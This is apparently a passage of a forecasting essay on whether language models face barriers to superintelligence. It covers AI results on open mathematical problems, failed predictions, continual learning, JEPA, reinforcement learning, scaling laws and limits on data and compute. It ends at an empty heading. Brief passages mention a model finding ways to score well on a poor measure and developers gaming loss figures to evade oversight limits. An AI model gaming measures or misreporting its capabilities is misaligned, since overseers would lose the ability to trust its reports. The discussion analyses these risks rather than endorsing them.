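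AI systems passed this test many times in 2026. In August, Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems. His favourite concerned the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, whereas the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Computers can find determinants quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find permanents. The model proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least about n² log log n additions and multiplications, barely more than the n² steps it takes to read the table.

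In November, Anthropic released a proof that no fixed power of n is enough. This result, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow called it the most important result in his field so far that year.

OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed within days. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that on a shape with n flat faces in d dimensions, one can walk between any two corners along at most n − d edges. A cube, for example, has six faces in three dimensions, and three edges are enough. Mathematicians found a counterexample in 2010, but some polynomial in n and d might still have limited the length of the walk. The new result shows that no polynomial does. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, counts this among her field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!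 And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

According to the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, if a low-degree polynomial with many yes-or-no inputs varies enough in value, at least one input must have a large effect by itself. This implies that quantum computers need some structure in a problem to gain an exponential advantage, at least when one counts how often they read the input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that an AI system found a proof, which builds on earlier work by human mathematicians. The key step is a new inequality, which the system obtained by pairing up inputs in a special way using determinants. A researcher set the problem and checked the results.

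The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the most famous of these problems. It is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to X differs from a standard estimate by little more than √X. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November he had worked out with Claude. A related problem that mathematicians solved long ago, with polynomials in place of whole numbers, helps show what was new in the proof.

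Sergei Stepanov's method for that problem counts the solutions of an equation by building a second polynomial in which every solution is a zero repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions. The repeats make the bound strong, and differentiating the polynomial detects them. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method does not carry over directly to the primes.

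Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the proof replaces each repeat with a theta lift, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had seen two ideas combine in a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right version of that combination. Claude then proposed a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge says would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and made dozens of comparable suggestions. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method were both old, but using a chain of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's method seems to have been new.

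Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, drew a similar distinction in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. He found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement contained many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day with several independent checkers. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. That is a limitation for mathematicians, who want to learn from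 proofs, but the prediction that models can only do what people already know how to do is still wrong.

### How much do the failures prove?

A confident "never" now deserves less trust. Thirty-five days before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050 as the date. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035. These people knew the subject well, but their dates were years or decades too late.

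But the record is biased. Events can disprove a claim that models will never do something but can't confirm it, so the only such claims that get settled are the wrong ones. People also enjoy retelling the embarrassing ones. Predictions with dates are a fairer sample because they can prove too optimistic or too pessimistic, and optimists have been wrong too. Bouchard points to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted in 2016 that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021, and to years of missed promises about self-driving cars.

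The best evidence comes from tests that people named beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis in remarks that thezvi quotes. People could once suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but the Riemann hypothesis had for years been the standard example of a warning sign.

In an October 2025 essay, Bouchard put the chance of human-like general intelligence by 2032 below 0.1% and predicted that language models would fail at several tasks, including making a novel scientific discovery and playing a video game they had never seen. Models did both within 14 months, at least if mathematics counts as science and simple grid games count as video games. Bouchard also predicted that they would fail to pick stocks that beat the market, and there is no comparably clear result on that.

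A bigger problem is that nearly all the predictions that failed were about tasks with exact answers. A chess game has a winner, a grid puzzle's solution is right or wrong, and Lean accepts a proof or rejects it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback there. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The success on ARC's games weakens this objection a little, since the models had to work out for themselves what counted as winning. But the objection remains, because a developer can still build thousands of similar games and score every attempt automatically.

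Several predictions of limits still stand in December 2026:

- Models need many orders of magnitude more data than a person to learn the same task. Carlini accepts this, although he doubts that it will stop progress in the next few years.
- Models have not shown the reliability of the most careful human work. Bouchard's standard is 99.999% wherever people reach it.
- Models have not shown that they can set the direction of a science. People posed all four of the problems above. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.
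- Models do not go on learning from experience in the way an employee does, which some critics consider the most important gap.
- Nobody has proved, for the Boolean circuits that underlie ordinary computers, that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least about n^2.25 steps. The good money is on a long wait, according to a December post on Computational Complexity, whose author's own advice was to wait 35 days.

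Carlini asks people who believe in a limit to commit to a test in advance, and suggests they choose the least impressive demonstration that would still change their mind. Settling P versus NP would impress everyone, so it is useless as an early sign. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could name tasks that people find trivial but no model would solve in the near future. He put the chance that models would solve them within a year or two at about 70%.

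After 2026, most sceptics would do better to predict failure at work that no program can grade than at another mathematical problem. The test should have human judges, a closing date and an agreed harness, since changing the harness alone raised GPT-6's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. A sceptic might predict that by the end of 2027 no system will plan fifty real weddings from the couples' own briefs and satisfy them as often as professional planners do. Someone who expects no barrier should have to take the other side of the same bet and say how much confidence they would lose if no system succeeded.

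## Do language models lack a kind of learning that intelligence needs?

A language model doesn't get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does, because its parameters stop changing when training ends. Whatever it works out with a user is lost after the conversation unless someone saves it as text. Many of the researchers who doubt that language models will reach superintelligence see this as the models' main defect. Others point to a poor grasp of the physical world, or to trouble applying old knowledge in new situations. Most of these critics think that machines could become superintelligent, but that the present approach lacks something necessary.

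### Learning from experience

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the models did not improve with practice the way a human assistant would.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel answered that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs contain a hundred such small judgements a day. He argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

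Models also need far more data than people do. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, so it probably overstates the gap.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, raises the deeper objection that a model trained to imitate people has no goal. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour, and argues that without a reward to show whether it has done well, such a model can't check its own beliefs. He repeated this at a conference in July 2026 and said that learning from fixed sets of human data had reached its ceiling, as 金 reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (2026).

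RL does give a model a goal, at least during training, and Sutton accepts part of this reply. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and says ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. But he counts AlphaProof, which has a proof checker, and Claude Code, which can run tests, among systems capable of true discovery. His criticism of pure imitation is convincing, but the leading systems no longer learn only by imitation.

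Sutton's objection to fixed parameters still applies to systems with checkers. On Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that "all learning is continual" and that only recent AI researchers would find this odd. He and Javed, his former student, believe the world is too complex for any system to learn in advance. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn as they act. Despite his concession about systems with checkers, Sutton still thinks the field needs fundamentally new ideas.

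### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who also made the argument about compounding errors, has not changed his view. He left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, and in September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In Seoul the next month, he acknowledged that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but said that most of the world is less predictable, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

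His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training on video works roughly as follows:

1. Take two related pieces of video, such as a few seconds and the few seconds that come next.
2. Run each piece through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. Have another network, the predictor, guess the second embedding from the first. The predictor can also take in an action, such as the movement of a robot's arm.
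4. Adjust the networks to make the guess closer to the real second embedding.

The system never has to reproduce the video, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict. Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova* gives LeCun's example of a pencil standing on a fingertip. Even a small child knows it will fall, but nobody knows in which direction. A network that must predict the next picture pixel by pixel often does best by averaging all the directions, which produces a blur. A JEPA can predict "fallen" and ignore the direction. To plan, it runs possible actions through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the embedding of the goal.

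The encoder can make prediction trivial by giving every video the same embedding. The predictor is then always right but has learned nothing. To prevent this, researchers add a rule that keeps the embeddings varied, or let the second encoder change only slowly.

The pencil example is a better argument against predicting video than against predicting text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can divide the probability among eight directions, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. JEPA also has much less of a track record than language models. AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars and may deploy its model in industry in 2027. Until then, LeCun's case rests more on the weaknesses of language models than on JEPA's results.

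### Applying old knowledge to new situations

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. Sutskever thought the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, in which new ideas would matter more than size. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

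The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them. He wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (2025), he wrote that human-level AI would not arrive in 2027 and probably not this decade. The mathematical results of 2026 fit poorly with his low opinion of language models but better with his remedy, since a model that writes proofs for Lean to check is already a hybrid of a neural network and a system of explicit rules.

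Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, made more specific predictions in *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025). He argued that a model can solve only scattered problems whose solutions are in its training data, and problems close to them. Models seem cleverer than this, he argued, because users pick the good ideas out of the output, supplying judgement that the model lacks. He expected GPT-5 and later models up to GPT-6 to bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. He also expected that RL would not generalise far beyond work that is easy to check, and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading.

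The last prediction has failed in mathematics, where GPT-6's results were more than subtle improvements. Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, that might invalidate his other predictions. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come close enough that his essay is worth rereading for anyone who relied on it. His prediction about RL has held up best.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

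If RL only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, it can't supply a kind of learning that the model lacks. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose that before RL a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate over the two problems rises from 5.5% to 45%.

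| Attempts (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more useful but has also narrowed what it can do. When both versions get 18 or more attempts, the one without RL does better.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher without RL when given 128 attempts at each problem. The researchers concluded that RL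 made the models favour reasoning they could already produce. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems they could solve.

However, a model with 128 attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. On recent competition problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning then stayed ahead of the base model even when both had many attempts.

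Longer RL training also changes the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, the trained model gained little or nothing when both were allowed many attempts. So RL can add abilities, but a short run on familiar problems may add none.

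For long tasks, the distinction matters less than it seems to. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of producing the whole proof is about one in 10³⁰, so no practical number of attempts would find it. If RL raises the success rate to 99% a step, the chance rises to 37%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but completing the proof is in practice a new ability. RL can only reward successes that sometimes happen, so developers start with easier problems and move to harder ones. This works best where there are plenty of problems and a program can check the answers.

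### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence for the chasm is a test in which leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

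That is good evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Measuring its growth would require scoring both kinds of work on the same scale over several generations of models, but open-ended work has no agreed scale. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer systems. The paper they cite dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 came out.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gives a good reason to expect such a gap. He argues in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that RL works best where a program can check the result, so programming improves faster than writing or consulting. In 2025 there were rumours of a universal checker from OpenAI that would have extended RL to every field, but nothing has come of them so far. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 essay, reports that large efforts to make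 RL generalise beyond checkable work have had little success, and that models show worse judgement than an intern in many parts of software engineering.

Being easy to check may not be enough to make a task easy for models to learn. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can try it from the same starting point. He uses this to explain why models were slow to learn to use ordinary websites, even though anyone can check whether an order went through. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but they can't build an imitation election or rerun a business's first three years to find out which decision made it succeed.

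On this account, language models can learn open-ended work, but they improve at it more slowly because they need so many lessons and each one takes longer to get. Patel himself says that GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did.

### Can systems learn without new parameters?

A model can learn within its context window, the text it can take in at once. New employees often need six months to become useful. If a window could hold six months of work, Patel notes, a model might learn the job without any change to its parameters. GPT-6 already does something like this on a small scale when it works out ARC's unfamiliar games faster than a typical person. In November 2026, Patel still cited people's ability to master a new video game quickly as a key difference between them and AI. That seems out of date for games as simple as ARC's.

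He has better objections to relying on the context window. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models can get worse on texts longer than those they trained on. The store of past text also keeps growing, while a person compresses experience into general lessons. And what one copy learns in its window isn't passed on to the other copies.

External memory helps with some of this. Carlini's compiler agents relied on shared notes, and commercial assistants keep files about their users. But notes lose information, which is why GPT-6 did much worse on ARC's games when notes were all it could keep. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* adds that Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant facts, such as a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies.

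The more ambitious option is to keep training the model. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the parameters that held old skills. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and points to an algorithm he and his colleagues developed, which keeps resetting little-used parts of a network so that it stays able to learn. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried another approach in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A model usually does a new task better with a worked example, so they trained the model to answer without the example as it would with one. One model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is real progress, but learning a few skills in sequence is still far from learning over years in a job.

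Optimists have been too early here as well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In late November, Patel still thought models lacked basic learning abilities.

A company might not need its models to learn as efficiently as people do. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* pointed out that tens of thousands of copies could do a job at once, pool their experience and build their own training exercises. Even if they needed a thousand times as much data as a person, they could learn the job sooner. The commenter added that this would not work for learning to win a war, because nobody can give each copy a separate war to learn from.

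### How long would the missing idea take to find?

The critics' own dates are not very distant. In March 2025, Ruthenis guessed 5 to 15 years, or 2030 to 2040. Sutskever's range is about 2030 to 2045. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that another approach may reach superintelligence soon even if language models don't.

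Patel has moved his forecast earlier but kept most of his diagnosis. In December 2025, he mocked the idea that automated AI researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said the better part of a decade. Results in mathematics and signs that AI was already speeding up its own development changed his mind. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

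In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models excel. He says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. It may not need to do that job to improve AI. A researcher can test a new training method by measuring how well the resulting model predicts text it has never seen, and good methods tend to help with many tasks, as the transformer did after being developed for translation. A narrow system that was good at this research could therefore produce a successor with the abilities it lacked.

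Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since a model will find ways to score well on a poor measure. Patel replies that there are many good measures, and that improvements in training data have come mostly from filtering and generating text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But the ability he considers missing may be among the hardest to measure quickly, because testing whether a system improves over six months in a job takes six months, unless someone finds a shorter test that predicts the result. The rejected papers also give reason to doubt that agents can yet choose their own research questions.

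The date depends heavily on how much of the search AI can speed up. Suppose finding the missing idea would take ten years at the pace of 2025. If AI makes all of the work ten times faster, finding it takes one year, but if half of the work is experiments that can't go any faster, it takes five and a half.

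## Could data, computing power or money run out first?

Training runs and the experiments that might turn up a missing idea both need chips, electricity and money. Training also needs text. A shortage of any of these would be a practical barrier and could delay superintelligence by years. The length of the delay depends on how much models gain from each extra unit of input, and a formula describes this gain for one part of training.

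### What ten times the compute buys

Developers measure a model's prediction error, or loss, on a sample of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens in the sample, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and summarised their losses in one scaling law:

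L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Together, these two terms are the reducible error. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

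A training run takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute allows only about three times the parameters and three times the text. If a developer splits the compute C optimally between parameters and text, the reducible error falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which here is about C^(−0.15). Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute.

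The published numbers were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered most of the original data from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early and had produced error bars so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, halving the reducible error takes about 49 times the compute, which is less than the published numbers implied. A separate fit to other text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives almost the same result.

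| Compute, with methods unchanged | Reducible error left (published fit) | Reducible error left (corrected fit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 66% |
| 100 times | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 34% | 29% |
| 10,000 times | 24% | 19% |

The total loss falls much less. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss under the corrected formula is 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.92.

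The formula is more reliable for allocating compute than for long-range forecasting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms its recommended split of compute between parameters and text. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its loss predictions get worse as one extrapolates to larger runs. The formula's constants also reflect the methods of 2022, and better methods change them.

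### Does the floor limit ability?

E measures how unpredictable text is, so it isn't a limit on how capable a language model can become. When a story is about to report the result of a coin toss, for example, a superintelligence would do no better than a child at guessing the next word.

The average loss also hides improvements on the tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step of a hard argument, and a better model raises the probability of the right step from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That drop would be almost impossible to see on a chart, even though the new model can follow arguments that the old one could not.

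In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on its own program code, measured before any reinforcement learning. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. It fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and the models that produced new mathematics.

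Pachocki proposes that AI companies use loss to set common limits on development until they can monitor their models better. He expects new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also says that progress in loss will look slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. This is plausible but hard to test because, as he says, the floor is unknown.

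Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not capture the effects of RL. The table gives figures from his post, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measured loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

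| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). He also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is, and that a limit on loss would push them towards heavier RL, which may be less safe. Those are good reasons not to regulate by loss alone, but they matter less to a forecaster, who can use the loss and the score together.

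Loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has started to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the test sample is small and reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has reached a limit.

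### The disappointment over GPT-4.5

Many people thought language models had hit a barrier in late 2024, when three news organisations reported within days of each other that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor answered that it was too early to conclude that scaling was over, since nobody knew how many of the obvious new ideas developers had tried. They also thought industry leaders' sudden change of position was a good reason not to trust those leaders' forecasts in either direction.

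In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so scaling had worked. The release still seemed to confirm the bad news, and Carlini feared a future of spending ten times as much on each model for a slight improvement. GPT-4.5 disappointed because o1 had already scored even higher by adding RL to a base model no better than GPT-4o's.

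According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Pessimists were right about this slowdown, but they mistook it for slow progress overall and expected it to last. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI. Anyone who had cut their forecast sharply after GPT-4.5 would have had to reverse most of the cut within about a year.

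### Will developers run out of text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI published the estimate as an update of its 2022 analysis. If trends continued, models would use all of this text some time between 2026 and 2032.

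How soon the text runs out depends on the kind of model. Under the corrected scaling law, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 270 times the 10²⁶ that most of this year's Claude models stayed below. But developers often train a smaller model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. For example, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model of about 170 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. Companies that do this will run out of text much sooner.

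Using up the supply of public text would not stop progress at once. With 300 trillion tokens, the corrected formula puts the text term B/D^β at 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. This is only a rough indication, because the calculation assumes about 600 times as much text as the largest of the original experiments used. It also concerns public text on average, and very little of that text records how people do most jobs.

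High-quality text is already getting more expensive. According to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit gets about $60 million a year from licensing. These sums are small compared with the cost of chips, so text looks more like a growing expense than an imminent limit.

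Developers can also generate text with a model. Researchers at Oxford found that models trained on other models' output can get worse as errors and simplifications build up over successive generations. The risk is greatest when nobody filters the output. In mathematics and programming, developers can use a proof checker or tests to remove mistakes, so synthetic data can be better than the average human-written text. Villalobos and colleagues also suggest transferring skills from subjects with plenty of data and finding methods that learn more from each token.

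*But won't we run out of data*, another companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a shortage would last only until somebody invented methods that learn from less text. People already learn from far less, so it is possible. This is a good argument against a fundamental barrier, but it is little help in predicting when such methods will arrive, because people had watched birds fly for all of human history before anyone built an aeroplane.

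### Chips and electricity

The amount of new AI computing capacity that companies install each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If this growth continued for another four years, companies would install 39 times as much each quarter as they do today. With unchanged methods, using 39 times the compute in a training run would remove about half of the remaining reducible error.

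Electricity may limit this growth before chip factories do. AI hardware has been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the power they need still grows about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years. Utilities can take years to build power stations and connect new sites to the grid. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate of all usable public text, so a developer following the formula might run short of text before power.

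No company seems to need a run of that size now. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and some far fewer. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³, so those models used at most about 170 times its compute. Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

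That makes the size of the largest run a poor measure of progress, but chips still matter. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A chip shortage would slow the search for better methods. METR recently found no foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling of the company's pace as evidence against the strongest claims that compute holds research back. He thinks compute could still hold it back later, particularly if some of the best methods only work at scales too large for researchers to test yet.

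### The rising price of reinforcement learning

RL supplied much of the progress that pretraining did not, but further gains from it may quickly become expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare training a reasoning model with more RL to letting it write out more reasoning before answering. Matching the improvement from 100 times as much reasoning took about 10,000 times as much RL training.

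Scaling up RL had looked cheap because developers started with so little of it. If pretraining costs $100 million and RL costs $1 million, ten times as much RL raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. The next tenfold increase brings it to $200 million, and the one after that to $1.1 billion. Ord argued that developers would soon be unable to keep scaling up RL without adding much to the total cost.

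Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found a ceiling as well as a rising price. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which describes a training recipe called ScaleRL, they spent over 400,000 hours of processor time on RL runs and found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^k)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max the rate that the run approaches but never passes, and C_half the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain. The exponent k sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and k is 1, it reaches 40% at C_half. Ten times that compute brings it to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only about three points.

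The curve was regular enough to predict the later part of a 100,000 processor-hour run from its beginning. But each ceiling was specific to a model, recipe and set of problems, and it rose with some changes to the recipe or with a larger starting model. The result is therefore a good reason not to extend one RL curve for years, but a much weaker reason to expect a final limit. Researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities or mainly makes existing ones reliable, but in either case RL can achieve more with a better base model. Ord's warning was sensible for the methods of 2025, but capability scores kept rising in 2026, when pretraining was improving again.

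### Who pays?

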